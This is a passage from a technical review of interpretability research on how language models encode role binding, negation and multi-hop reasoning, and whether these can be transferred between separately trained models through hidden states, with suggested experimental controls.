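so a probe trained on that pair learns a direction that depends on both words. It transfers to driver and passenger only if driver − passenger points roughly the same way as doctor − nurse, and it gives reversed answers if the two differences point in opposite ways. The failure therefore doesn't rule out a general rule for binding, but nor do the high scores within pairs establish one.

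Probing at the word itself is fairer, because the probe only has to tell whether that word is the agent, whatever the word is. In this test, probes on the whole state reached accuracies of 0.59 to 0.64 on new word pairs, while probes on the workspace stayed at 0.51 to 0.52. The whole state seems to contain some information about roles that doesn't depend on the word, though a linear probe recovers it poorly. It is hard to say more from only three word pairs.

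### Steering and removing the workspace

In the steering tests, a push changed whom the Gemma models named as the agent. On Gemma-3-12B, it moved the log-odds by +0.94 in one direction and −0.99 in the other, compared with −0.01 for a random push. But it didn't change binding any more than the controls did. Gemma-3-27B-IT shows this most clearly, because Dawlah and colleagues tried three strengths:

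| Strength of push | Change in answer (log-odds) | Binding score | Binding score, absent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.33 | −0.013 | −0.016 |
| 128 | 0.65 | −0.057 | −0.056 |
| 256 | 1.26 | −0.181 | −0.216 |

The scores are negative, so the gap widened slightly instead of shrinking. Pushing along the direction for an uninvolved chef or farmer had about the same effect. On Qwen3.6-27B, the binding score was also indistinguishable from the controls, and the push didn't steer the answers the way it did for Gemma.

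Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the workspace can steer what a model reports about roles without containing the representation that assigns them. The steering result supports this less strongly than the probes do. They fitted the steering direction by averaging the gradient of the difference between the two answer words' scores over a pool of sentences, in some of which the target was the agent and in others the patient. Such a direction is built to favour one answer whatever the sentence says, so there was little reason to expect it to change binding. Their alternative, the difference between average hidden states for the two roles, was too unstable at the sentence end to use. A check that the editing method could exchange one word for another also failed on all three models.

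In their third experiment, Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions from the hidden state and compared the damage on questions about roles with the damage on questions about which participant fitted a professional description. Removing these directions at the target word in Gemma-3-27B-IT lowered accuracy on roles from 99 to 74 percent. The model lost 27.5 percentage points more of its log-odds margin on roles than on the other questions. When a random subspace was removed instead, the difference was 0.6 points. Three versions of the workspace gave similar results, but removing the workspace at the end of the sentence did no harm.

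Qwen3.6-27B showed almost no such damage. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on roles fell from 88 to 74 percent, but its accuracy on the comparison questions fell too, and the two kinds of question already differed in difficulty. The study therefore counts binding damage only in Gemma-3-27B-IT. That model is larger than Gemma-3-12B and is the only one of the three that was instruction-tuned, so either property might explain the difference.

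The damage is consistent with the probe results. A model might need the workspace's vector for "doctor" as a filler when it binds the doctor to a role, but store the resulting binding elsewhere.

### Roles in whole hidden states

The DISCOVER study by McCoy and colleagues (August 2026) looked for binding in whole hidden states. The researcher chooses a set of fillers and roles, and a training procedure finds the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that bring W(Σ fₖ ⊗ rₖ) + b as close as possible to a network's own vectors. The researcher then replaces the network's vectors with the calculated ones and checks whether the output stays correct. McCoy and colleagues began with small networks, including some trained to reverse lists of letters. In those networks, the calculated vectors preserved at least 99.98 percent of the correct answers when roles recorded each letter's position from both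 ends, but performed very poorly when every letter had the same role.

They then applied the method to seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They gave each model sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" and took the hidden state at the full stop. A separately trained network could reconstruct every sentence from this one vector. It could still reconstruct every sentence when it instead received the vector calculated using the roles subject, verb and object.

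In these sentences, however, the subject is always the first noun. With more varied sentences, roles based on word position fitted the vectors much better than grammatical roles did. The full stop seems to store mainly the order of the words, from which a reader could work out who did what. The experiment also couldn't show that the language models use the structure, because a new network read the vectors.

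A further experiment with GPT-OSS-20b addressed both problems. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's hidden states for the task input, at every layer, while it did arithmetic, syllogisms, code execution and three kinds of sentence transformation. Roles designed for each task worked best, and accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks. Editing single filler–role pairs also changed the answers as intended. When they moved "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model responded as if the economists were polite. This kind of edit succeeded 98 percent of the time, and the average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3 percent. In a separate test, edits that followed grammatical structure worked well, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed.

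These results still allow a codebook of word–role pairs, since the fitted model could have learned each pair separately. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out of the fitting, for example by excluding every sentence with a particular noun as its subject, and predicted the excluded sentences' vectors from the rest. If the code has no general rule, the best strategy for a sentence with n new pairs is to place the n leftover words in the n leftover positions at random, which succeeds with probability 1/n!. Accuracy was well above this level for all seven models' full stops, and for GPT-OSS-20b on every task except arithmetic.

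This is the strongest evidence here that language models bind words to roles by a rule. One important limit is that McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs from the fitting procedure but not from the language models' training. A model might therefore arrange its vectors regularly for familiar pairs but be unable to extend that arrangement to new ones. The researchers point out that networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" was only ever a subject often made mistakes when it became an object.

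The two studies are compatible because DISCOVER fits the whole hidden state, where Dawlah and colleagues' probes also succeeded. A successful linear probe is not evidence for simple addition over tensor products, because *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang, 2026) derives linear probing and several other interpretability methods from the tensor product account.

### Carrying roles from one model to another

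If two models share only the workspace's word directions, a translated message may name the participants but lose their roles. The researcher can still bind participants to roles by choosing where to put each vector. Murphy and Brostow rotated the difference between two word vectors, such as elephant and dog, into Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that also processes images, and added it to the left or right half of a picture containing two dogs. In 92 percent of tests, the model reported the new object in that half alone. The vector specified the object, but the researchers set its location by choosing where to add the vector. The format of Li and colleagues' messages about objects and attributes similarly supplied the binding by grouping each object's attributes.

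Transferring whole hidden states could preserve roles, but only if the map was fitted on suitable examples. Suppose that the sender represents a filler f in role r as A_r f, and the receiver represents the same word's vector g in that role as B_r g. The map M must then satisfy

M A_r f ≈ B_r g

for every role. If all the fitting examples have the word as agent, they may leave M undetermined for patients. A map fitted on the subjects of factual prompts, like the one in *Plato's Key*, could therefore transfer countries well and roles badly.

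The sender and receiver must also use the same kinds of role. If the sender uses "first noun" and the receiver uses "agent", a linear map would have to send the first noun to the agent role in active sentences and to the patient role in passive ones. It can't, because it treats the first noun's term the same way whatever else is in the sum. McCoy and colleagues found that different roles worked best at different places and for different tasks, so such a mismatch is plausible even between models that both use tensor products.

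One token may also not be enough. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the hidden states at the word in question, changes to fillers worked almost as well as before, but changes to roles worked much less well. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that a single token can hold information about several entities, but that models make limited use of the information about earlier ones. A receiver might therefore fail to answer from a vector that contains the binding. The best layer may also vary. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) located the signals for two ways of retrieving bound entities in layers 12 to 19 and the signals for a third in layers 6 to 12.

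Models of different sizes may also organise roles differently. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) found that neurons that respond selectively to agents helped small models but interfered in large ones.

### Losing track of entities

Direct evidence about binding between models is scarce. The closest study, *XBridge* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), examines whether the receiver can identify the right entity at all. The sender reads a document, and the receiver has to answer a question about it. A trained bridge lets the receiver use the sender's last-layer hidden states. A separate channel passes on the document's words, converted to the receiver's vocabulary.

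With Llama-3.1-8B as sender and Qwen2.5-7B as receiver, the F1 scores (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, were:

| What the receiver gets | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Question only | 24.6 |
| Question and bridge | 30.3 |
| Question and words | 56.5 |
| Question, bridge and words | 78.8 |

Yang and colleagues then replaced the correct answer in 100 documents with an unrelated entity, such as Bong Joon Ho for Christopher Nolan. They made the replacement in the words, in the text from which the sender computed its hidden states, or in both:

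| Words | Hidden states | Original entity in answer | Substitute in answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 45 | 0 | 55 |
| Substitute | Substitute | 4 | 37 | 59 |
| Substitute | Original | 5 | 37 | 58 |
| Original | Substitute | 45 | 0 | 55 |

The entity in the answer depended on the words, not the hidden states. Yang and colleagues conclude that continuous bridges convey context but do not preserve which entities it concerns.

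That conclusion may be too general. The bridge was trained while the receiver could also read the document's words, so training put little pressure on it to convey names, and there were only 587 training examples. In *Plato's Key*, rotated hidden states did convey which country or person a prompt was about. The bridge's contribution is also uncertain, because the receiver scored 78.4 when it read the document as ordinary text. Some of the rise from 56.5 to 78.8 may come from training the receiver to handle an unfamiliar input format. A mismatched-message control, using hidden states from another document, would help separate the effect of this training from the effect of the content.

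XBridge also doesn't test roles, since replacing Christopher Nolan with Bong Joon Ho changes a filler but not the relations. No published study appears to have reversed agent and patient in a sender and checked whether a separately trained receiver's answer changes to match.

This test would be easy to build from the methods above. The sender reads "The doctor treated the nurse" or its reverse, and the receiver gets the translated hidden states and has to say who did the treating. The receiver should get credit only if it answers correctly for both sentences, because a receiver with a bag of concepts would give the same answer to each and be right about one. Running a self-swap first would show which tokens and layers the receiver needs. The researcher could then fit the map with some words appearing only as agents and test those words in the patient role. Success would show that the sender's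 way of binding words to roles carries over to pairings the map was never fitted on.

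## Testing negation

A codebook can have an entry for "not happy" because the phrase is common enough for a model to store whole. To represent a negation it hasn't stored, a model needs an operator, a single rule that turns the vector for any statement into the vector for its negation. Negation is also easy to score because it reverses a statement's truth value without changing its topic.

### Negating unseen statements

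1. Choose statements that the receiver can handle in both forms when it reads them as text. This excludes more than one might expect. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models repeated their original answer under negation in 37 to 71 percent of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?"
2. Record the sender's hidden states for affirmed and negated versions of the training statements, and estimate the operation from them. The simplest estimate is the average difference.
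3. Translate the operation with a map fitted on other text.
4. Apply it to the receiver's hidden states for statements whose predicates played no part in the estimate.
5. Ask the receiver whether each statement is true, and separately what it is about.

The test statements must include false ones. A vector that only pushes the receiver towards answering "false" would appear to negate every true statement, but would fail on "Paris is in Australia", whose negation is true.

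To see why this matters, let b be +1 if the un-negated statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let the polarity p be +1 for an affirmed statement and −1 for a negated one. The truth value of the whole is then

t = p × b.

Negating an affirmed statement changes t by −2b, which lowers t for true statements and raises it for false ones. No fixed step along a truth direction can do both. A fixed step can change p, however, leaving the receiver's later layers to compute t. Models seem to represent these quantities separately. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found three orthogonal directions in Llama-2, one each for truth, the truth of the un-negated statement, and polarity.

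Scoring the result with a truth probe instead of the receiver's answer is risky. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) fitted a truth direction on affirmed statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The direction ranked a true statement above a false one 98.1 percent of the time when both were affirmed, but only 7.9 percent of the time when both were negated. A direction fitted on both forms ranked the negated statements correctly 95.4 percent of the time. The reversal also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found it in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but by the middle layers probes trained on affirmed statements also worked on negated ones. The researcher should therefore change the polarity early, before the receiver has computed whether the statement is true.

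A fixed step may also be the wrong kind of operator. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two mechanisms in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One suppresses concepts related to the negated phrase. The more prominent one builds a vector for the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promotes liquids and solids. "Not Monday" would presumably need to promote the other days of the week, and it is hard to see how one fixed vector could produce both effects. The researcher should therefore also test operators whose effect depends on the statement, such as a matrix, and choose them in advance. The paper also traces many wrong answers to late-layer attention that favours simple shortcuts. Disabling that attention greatly improved accuracy, so a receiver that answers badly may still have processed the negation correctly.

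### Applying negation twice

Several different operations can negate a statement once. Applying them repeatedly to an affirmed statement, with polarity +1, tells them apart:

| Operation on the polarity | Once | Twice | Three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add −2 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| Set to −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Reflect (change the sign) | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Reverse and halve | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.125 |

Only the last two operations return an affirmed statement when applied twice. A receiver that picks the nearest entry would classify −3 as an ordinary negation, because −3 is closer to −1 than to +1.

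*"Not not bad" is not "bad"* (Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom, 2013) proposes that negation reverses and shrinks part of a word's vector. It divides the vector into a domain, such as colour, and a value, such as blue. Negation leaves the domain unchanged and multiplies the value by −μ, where μ is between 0 and 1. "Not bad" is then weaker praise than "good", and "not not bad" is weaker criticism than "bad". Statements that are clearly true or false are better test items than graded adjectives, because a weakened value is harder to confuse with a failed reversal in such statements.

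The researcher could undo an additive step by adding +2 instead of −2, but that requires knowing beforehand that the statement is negated. Ishibashi, Sudoh and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection-based Word Attribute Transfer*, faced this problem when turning words such as "king" into "queen". With one common set of word vectors, a difference vector found the right counterpart for 62.5 percent of gendered words when they chose the sign for each word, and for 25 percent when they always added it. A reflection needs no such choice:

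Ref(v) = v − 2 [(v − c)·a / (a·a)] a.

Here c is a point on a mirror and a is a vector perpendicular to the mirror. The formula finds how far v lies from the mirror and on which side, then moves v to the same distance on the other side. Applying the formula again returns v to its original position.

Using a single mirror to map words to their antonyms scored 0 percent on both sets of word vectors. Computing a different mirror for each word raised the scores to 28.8 and 33.5 percent, but a second reflection is then not guaranteed to restore the original. These results don't rule out a mirror for negating statements, because negation differs from antonymy in that soup that isn't hot may be lukewarm rather than cold.

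Translating a reflection takes more care than translating a step. It can be written as

v − 2 [w·(v − c)] d, with w·d = 1,

where w reads the polarity and d is the direction of movement. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the rules for translating each. If T is the matrix of the map from sender to receiver, the movement becomes Td, since the map's shift cancels as before. To read the polarity in the receiver, we have to bring the receiver's vector back to the sender's space. If S is the matrix of the map in that direction, w becomes Sᵀw. The product of the two translated vectors is w·(STd), which equals 1 if S exactly reverses T. Separately fitted maps usually won't reverse each other exactly, so the researcher should rescale one of the vectors to make the product 1. Otherwise the translated operator will not undo itself, even if the sender's did.

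The test sentences also need checking, because two negatives do not always cancel in ordinary language. *From No to Know* (2025) cites "I ain't got no money" and the Spanish "No vi a nadie" ("I didn't see anyone"), in which the second negative reinforces or completes the first. "It is false that the door is not open" is a safer test sentence, provided the receiver understands it when given it as text.

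### Negating the right part

"Not red and square" and "red and not square" contain the same words but describe different things. Suppose the receiver must choose from a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. "Not red and square" is meant to pick out the blue square, but it can also mean "not both red and square", which fits three of the four, so a comma or a rewording such as "square but not red" is advisable.

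| Code | "Square but not red" | "Red but not square" |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional code | blue square | red circle |
| Bag of concepts | same answer to both, probably red square | same answer to both, probably red square |
| Codebook with an entry for each phrase | blue square | red circle |
| Codebook without these entries | whatever the nearest familiar phrase describes | whatever the nearest familiar phrase describes |

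A codebook with the right entries gives the same answers as a compositional code, so the researcher has to hold out some phrases. The remaining phrases must include each colour and shape in both affirmed and negated form. The receiver should get credit only if it answers both phrases in a pair correctly.

A single polarity coordinate for the whole message cannot pass this test, because it would be −1 for both phrases. The code has to attach the negation to the colour or to the shape, which is a binding problem like assigning roles. As with roles, the researcher must not solve this problem for the receiver. Adding a negation vector only at the word "red" would show the receiver what is negated, so the message should be one vector for the whole phrase.

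Hermann and colleagues describe a different scope error. In "This car is not blue", the negation should affect the colour and not the car. They show that in a model which combines words the same way at every step, the negation also affects the car, so the result is not blue but not quite a car either. Asking the receiver about the topic as well as the truth value would detect this error.

### One direction for several languages

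The best causal evidence on negation concerns transfer between languages within one model. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues studied six models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (October 2026). They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in negation, in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they made a steering vector from the average difference over 150 pairs. While the model translated a new sentence, they added the vector at one layer to introduce a negation, or subtracted it to remove one. The test sentences had predicates that did not appear in the 150 pairs.

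A change counted only if the translation had the intended polarity, was in the right language, wasn't degenerate and kept the rest of the content. Across the six models and four languages, the English direction added negation in 48 to 100 percent of cases and removed it in 77 to 99 percent. Random vectors of the same length typically added no negation and removed it in at most 8 percent of cases. In the three models that Nguyen and colleagues tested further, the English direction also worked at least 85 percent of the time on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian.

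A codebook of negated phrases can't explain these results, because the same vector worked on new predicates. But the vector may do little more than insert or delete the word "not". In Gemma-3-4B, Nguyen and colleagues found a single sparse-autoencoder feature that is active on the negation markers of all four languages, and changing that feature alone reversed the polarity in 91 to 97 percent of cases. The model could then combine the marker with the verb as it does when it reads ordinary text, and the experiment would resemble sending "blue" and "square" as separate parts. Translation also requires the model only to pass the negation on, not to work out whether the negated sentence is true.

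Some evidence suggested that subtracting the direction affected more than the marker. In 44 Chinese examples, the models had expressed the negation with words such as "unwilling", and the subtraction reversed 68 percent of them, for example to "want". However, the Chinese sentences contained the usual marker, so deleting it would have had the same effect.

The study also bears on double negation, although Nguyen and colleagues did not present it that way. They chose the sign by hand and added 2, 4 or 6 times the average difference. On the polarity scale above, one average difference is a step of −2, so these strengths would take an affirmed sentence from +1 to −3, −7 or −11. Each strength is equivalent to adding the vector an even number of times. If adding it twice undid the negation, the result would have been an affirmed sentence, but it was usually a negated one. This result applies only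 to the added vector, and the models themselves could process two negatives differently.

### Why similarity scores can miss negation

Sentence encoders, which turn a text into a single vector for comparing texts by similarity, seem to give the opposite result. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (Mohr, Dujany and colleagues, 2026) compared the vector for a term with the vectors for its dictionary definition and for the same definition with "not" inserted, such as "is not a warm-blooded vertebrate". It then measured how well similarity separated correct definitions from negated ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best encoder without further training scored 0.470, slightly below chance.

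Training an encoder on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms and definitions raised the score only to 0.528. Adding altered definitions as examples of what not to match raised it to 0.984. But the same rule inserted "not" in the training and test definitions, so the encoder may have learned mainly to reject definitions containing that word. Without a control using correct definitions that contain "not", the 0.984 is weak evidence of a general negation operator.

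The low scores are compatible with a perfectly usable negation direction. Suppose that "open" has the vector (10, 1) and "not open" has (10, −1), where the first number stands for the topic and the second for polarity. Adding (0, −2) negates "open" exactly, and a decoder that reads the second number never makes a mistake. But the cosine similarity between the two vectors is

(10 × 10 − 1 × 1) / (10² + 1²) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98.

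Some definitions match their terms much better than others for reasons unrelated to negation, and those differences can easily swamp a gap of 0.02.

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, measured this effect in CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in one space. CLIP ranked images almost identically for "a dog" and "no dog", and for similar pairs (correlation 0.94). For queries of the form "no X", it ranked an image without X above an image with X only about 12 percent of the time. Yet the vector from "X" to "not X" pointed in a similar direction for different objects, with an average cosine of 0.62, and ranking images by that vector alone was right 70 percent of the time.

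They then split each query's vector into a part along the object's vector and a remainder. Amplifying the remainder raised accuracy on "no X" from 12 to about 66 percent. The information about negation was therefore present, but the similarity score gave it too little weight. This explanation doesn't hold for "neither A nor B", where the remainder pointed the wrong way and gave the right answer only 17 percent of the time, so amplifying it didn't help.

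CLIP also behaved like a bag of concepts. Its scores for two-object queries were close to the average of its scores for the two objects, even when the query excluded both. This is why "red square" is the likely error in the scope test.

### Negation between models

A negation direction transfers more easily between languages inside one model than between models. The same weights process English and French, so their negation directions already lie in one latent space and need no map. Two separately trained models could each have a good negation direction, but a map between their latent spaces could fail to align the two.

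*Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (Freenor and Alvarez, 2025) comes closest to a test between models. It studies sentence encoders whose vectors all have the same length and so lie on a sphere. For each training pair, Freenor and Alvarez rotated the sphere to bring the original sentence's vector to a fixed reference point, then recorded the step from there to the negated sentence's vector. They averaged these steps and applied the average to new sentences. Across three encoders and seven languages, the predicted vector's cosine similarity to the true negated sentence's vector averaged 0.788. Averaging the differences without first rotating to a common reference point worked about as well.

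Despite its name, this operation moves each sentence's vector a fixed distance along the sphere rather than reflecting it. Freenor and Alvarez's formula for applying two small operations in succession implies that negating twice moves the vector about twice as far as negating once.

They also learned the step in one encoder, text-embedding-3-large, mapped it to another, bge-m3, and compared the predictions with bge-m3's own vectors for negated sentences. The similarity was 0.80 to 0.82 for English and 0.63 to 0.66 for Zulu. These figures are hard to interpret without the score for leaving the sentence unchanged, which would be 0.98 in the example of "open" and "not open". The English scores were about the same for making a sentence polite or conditional as for negating it, so they may mostly reflect the content the sentences share. No receiver had to use the predicted vector to answer a question.

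No published study appears to have moved a negation operator between separately trained text-generating models and checked the receiving model's answers. Steering vectors for other concepts do work after being mapped between models, and *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) found that rotated ones kept much of their effect, so a negation direction might also transfer. A researcher could begin by mapping Nguyen and colleagues' English direction from Qwen3.5-9B into Llama-3.1-8B and repeating the translation task. If that worked, the receiving model would still have to classify true and false statements correctly, return to the affirmative when the same operator is applied a second time, and distinguish "square but not red" from "red but not square".

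## Testing chains of reasoning steps

A receiver that negates a statement twice applies the same operation to its own result, but most chains combine different operations. For example, to find the birthplace of the author of *Emma*, a model has to go from the book to Jane Austen, then from Jane Austen to Steventon. Each step is called a hop, and Jane Austen is the intermediate result.

Researchers can test chaining between models in two ways. In a handover, the sender works out the intermediate result and the receiver applies the next reasoning step to it. In a relay, several models each apply one step to the result so far and pass it on. A relay is more demanding because every message after the first is computed from the previous one, so errors can build up.

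### Controls for a handover

Suppose the sender reads "Bob has box D" and three similar lines about other people, while the receiver reads "Box D contains green" and three similar lines about other boxes. The receiver must output the colour in Bob's box. Neither model has enough information to answer alone.

The researcher should first check each hop in words. The sender must be able to name Bob's box, and the receiver must be able to name the colour when its prompt contains "box D" in place of the vector. The receiver's score on that prompt is the best to expect from a transmitted vector. Testing the hops separately can overestimate how well a model combines them. Khandelwal and Pavlick found in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) that, depending on the task, Llama 3 3B failed on 20 to 100 percent of the two-hop items whose hops it could do separately. On a smaller set of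 tasks, the failure rate fell from 72 percent for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39 percent for the 405-billion-parameter one.

The final answer must also not reach the receiver directly. This is easy to ensure with invented boxes and owners. With real facts, a sender that reads about the birthplace of the author of *Emma* may already have retrieved Steventon, and its hidden state may contain that answer. Models can also associate a subject with an answer without following the chain. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) checks for such shortcuts by removing parts of the question. If a model answers "Ottawa" to both "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?" and "What is the capital of Stephen Harper?", its answer to the first question is poor evidence that it used Canada as an intermediate step.

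Finally, changing the intermediate result should change the answer in a predictable way. With the mismatched-message control that Zhang and Emu applied to latent messages, a researcher can predict only that accuracy will fall if the content matters. In a chain, the researcher can also predict which wrong answer the receiver will give. If a message about box A replaces the message about box D, the receiver should report box A's colour.

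Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, arranged their items so that rival explanations predict different answers. They studied two Ouro models, which pass each text through the same layers four times, and moved information between two runs of one model. Both runs asked for the colour in the same person's box. For example, Bob might have box D in the first run, with red inside. In the second run he has box A, which contains blue, while box D contains green. Mu and Wang took the attention queries at the last token of the first run, which determine what the model looks up earlier in the text, and put them into the second run. The answers in the second run were:

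| What the queries carry over | Predicted answer | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | blue | 15.5% | 9.0% |
| The box | green | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| The first run's answer | red | 13.3% | 8.2% |
| The position of that answer in the text | yellow | 26.2% | 34.8% |

Guessing would give each colour 25 percent of the time. The queries most often conveyed the box and seldom the answer, but many of the larger model's answers followed the position. Counting only how often the answer changed would have mixed up these three effects. A similar swap did not redirect answers to questions about real facts.

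### Models that skip the intermediate result

A sender can pass on an intermediate result only if it computes one. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for intermediate results in tasks such as finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish, which takes "bogus" to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to earlier hidden states to see which words those states make most likely. In Llama 3 3B, the English antonym appeared clearly before the Spanish word. But when the task was to go from a film to its director's birth year, they found no sign of the director, even when the model got the year right.

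This direct route was more common when a single fixed transformation mapped the input vectors to the vectors for the final answers. How well such a transformation fitted a task accounted for 65 percent of the variation between tasks in how visible the intermediate result was. Visibility was only weakly related to accuracy. The model may therefore have stored some two-hop relations as if they were single facts.

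The lack of a visible director doesn't prove that the model skipped that step. The logit lens finds only what resembles the model's output words, and Khandelwal and Pavlick searched for the first token of each name, which may be only "Martin". But a second decoding method gave similar results. Khandelwal and Pavlick also moved hidden states between tasks that share their first hop, for example from a prompt asking for a German antonym to one asking for a Spanish antonym. In the antonym tasks, this made the second prompt's original answer much less likely and the Spanish antonym of the first prompt's word more likely, so the model uses the intermediate result in those tasks.

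Some tasks also have more than one route. Adding 100 to a number and doubling the sum gives the same result as doubling the number and adding 200. To predict how replacing the intermediate result will change the answer, a researcher has to know which route the model takes. For a handover, giving the sender a prompt with only the first hop is safer.

### Where the next hop reads its input

Even a correct intermediate result can fail to help if it appears in too late a layer. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested this within single models. The prompts asked for a fact about an entity described indirectly, such as "the country of citizenship of" some person. At the last token of the description, Shi replaced the hidden state with the one the same model computes for the country's name in the sentence "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the replacement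 helped in layers 2 to 10 and failed in late layers. In Qwen3-8B, it helped in layers 6 to 12. Accuracy rose from 3–6 percent to 20–26 percent, compared with 22–34 percent when the prompt named the country outright.

The effect of replacing an intermediate step depends on the token as well as the layer. In *MicroLens* (2026), Gemma-3-4B completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Replacing Texas with another state at the token for Dallas made the model give the other state's capital. The same replacement at the last token did not, although Texas was readable there.

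A model may also represent an item differently when it is about to output the item's name than when it has just read it. Shi fine-tuned models on new facts, such as a person's change of citizenship. The models could then state the new country at least 97 percent of the time, but correctly answered only about 30 percent of questions that needed a further fact about it. At the point where the next reasoning step uses the country, their hidden states were no closer to the new country than before fine-tuning. Inserting the hidden state that the model has after reading the new country's name raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28 percent to 54–55 percent on one form of these questions. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent.

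*Feature Resemblance* (2026) derives a similar problem in a simplified setting. A network that learns to go from A to B and from B to C doesn't automatically connect the two, because it represents B differently as an output and as an input. It also needs training examples that go from B to B. When one model passes a vector to another, even a well-translated vector could therefore fail because it represents an output rather than an input. The researcher should test the sender's hidden state both for a name it has read and for a name it has worked out.

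### The Pythia handover

*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, from June 2026, is the study that comes closest to a handover between separately trained language models. Each of its 396 questions came with a passage and required several steps of reasoning. Pythia-160M processed the passage and question, and a linear map translated its layer-8 hidden states for layer 16 of Pythia-410M. The map fitted well, as the translated vectors, after scaling to unit length, had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 to Pythia-410M's own.

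The researchers counted an answer as correct if the output contained the right word or phrase anywhere:

| What the receiver got | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 0.088 |
| The sender's text in place of the passage | 0.083 |
| Its own hidden states, put back unchanged | 0.088 |
| Translated vectors added at low strength | 0.093 |
| A blend of its own states and translated ones | 0.049 |
| Translated vectors as replacements | 0.003 |
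| The same, rescaled to normal length | 0.008 |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0.000 |

Adding the translated vectors produced no detectable gain (the 95 percent interval runs from −0.4 to +1.3 percentage points). Using them as replacements reduced accuracy almost to zero.

The missing gain is weak evidence, because this task could barely have detected a working channel. Text does work as a channel, yet the receiver got two fewer questions right with the sender's text than with no message. The receiver had read the whole passage even without a message, so the sender, a smaller model that had read the same passage, had little to add. The receiver was also very poor at the task. In an audit of 65 outputs that contained the answer's letters, 31 had them only inside other text and 29 mentioned the answer incidentally. Only five answered the question, all from the text relay.

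A better task would give the sender information that the receiver lacks but could use if it received it as text. The made-up lists that Cheng, Das and Ramnath used meet both conditions. Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly when its prompt included the list, so any failure with latent messages would have come from the channel.

Other choices also made success unlikely. The low-strength condition multiplied the translated vectors by 0.01, so even a vector as long as the receiver's own would have changed the hidden state by only 1 percent. Putting the receiver's own states back checks that the software works, but a self-swap would use the receiver's states for a different question. The researchers also tested only one layer, two thirds of the way through the receiver. If Pythia-410M reads intermediate results as early as the Qwen models do, the vectors were inserted too late.

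Replacing the receiver's vectors with translated ones did damage partly because the translated vectors were too short, with an average length of about 0.85 compared with about 69 for the receiver's own. But rescaling them recovered only two or three more correct answers. A vector of the right length with a cosine similarity of 0.97 still differs from its target by about 23 percent of its length. If hidden states for different passages mostly point the same way, an error of that size can be larger than the differences between them. Translated vectors from the wrong question did about as much damage as those from the right one, which fits this explanation.

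*Plato's Key* succeeded with a replacement at a single token, while the Pythia experiment replaced states across the whole prompt and so introduced errors throughout it. The Pythia result therefore shows that a close average fit isn't enough to make vectors usable, but it doesn't settle whether the two models represent intermediate results in compatible ways.

### A relay of four cells

*What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on relays. Each of its relays consists of four "cells" that share one frozen copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and one adapter, so the cells differ only in what they receive. They calculate with whole numbers from 0 to 16, modulo 17, dividing each result by 17 and keeping the remainder.

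1. Cell 1 reads the starting value and sends a message consisting of two vectors of 896 numbers.
2. Cells 2 to 4 each read a description of one operation in ordinary language, take in the previous cell's message, and send a new one. A cell without an operation passes the value on.
3. A learned projection adds the last message to a hidden state of the frozen model, whose output layer then picks one of 17 answers.

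All 12 operations had the form ax + b. The relays trained on single operations and on sequences of two or three. Marincat held out 12 two-step and 60 three-step sequences and described the operations in new wording for the test.

The experiment compared ten matched pairs of relays, formed from five sets of initial weights with two orders of training data each. Each pair had a restricted relay, in which every cell could read only its own line of the problem, and a global relay, in which every cell could read all four lines. Chance accuracy is 1 in 17, or 0.059.

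| | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted relays, median accuracy | 0.834 | 0.699 |
| Nine of the ten global relays, range | 0.05–0.11 | 0.06–0.10 |
| The remaining global relay | 0.567 | 0.843 |
| Median advantage of restricted over global | 0.765 | 0.605 |

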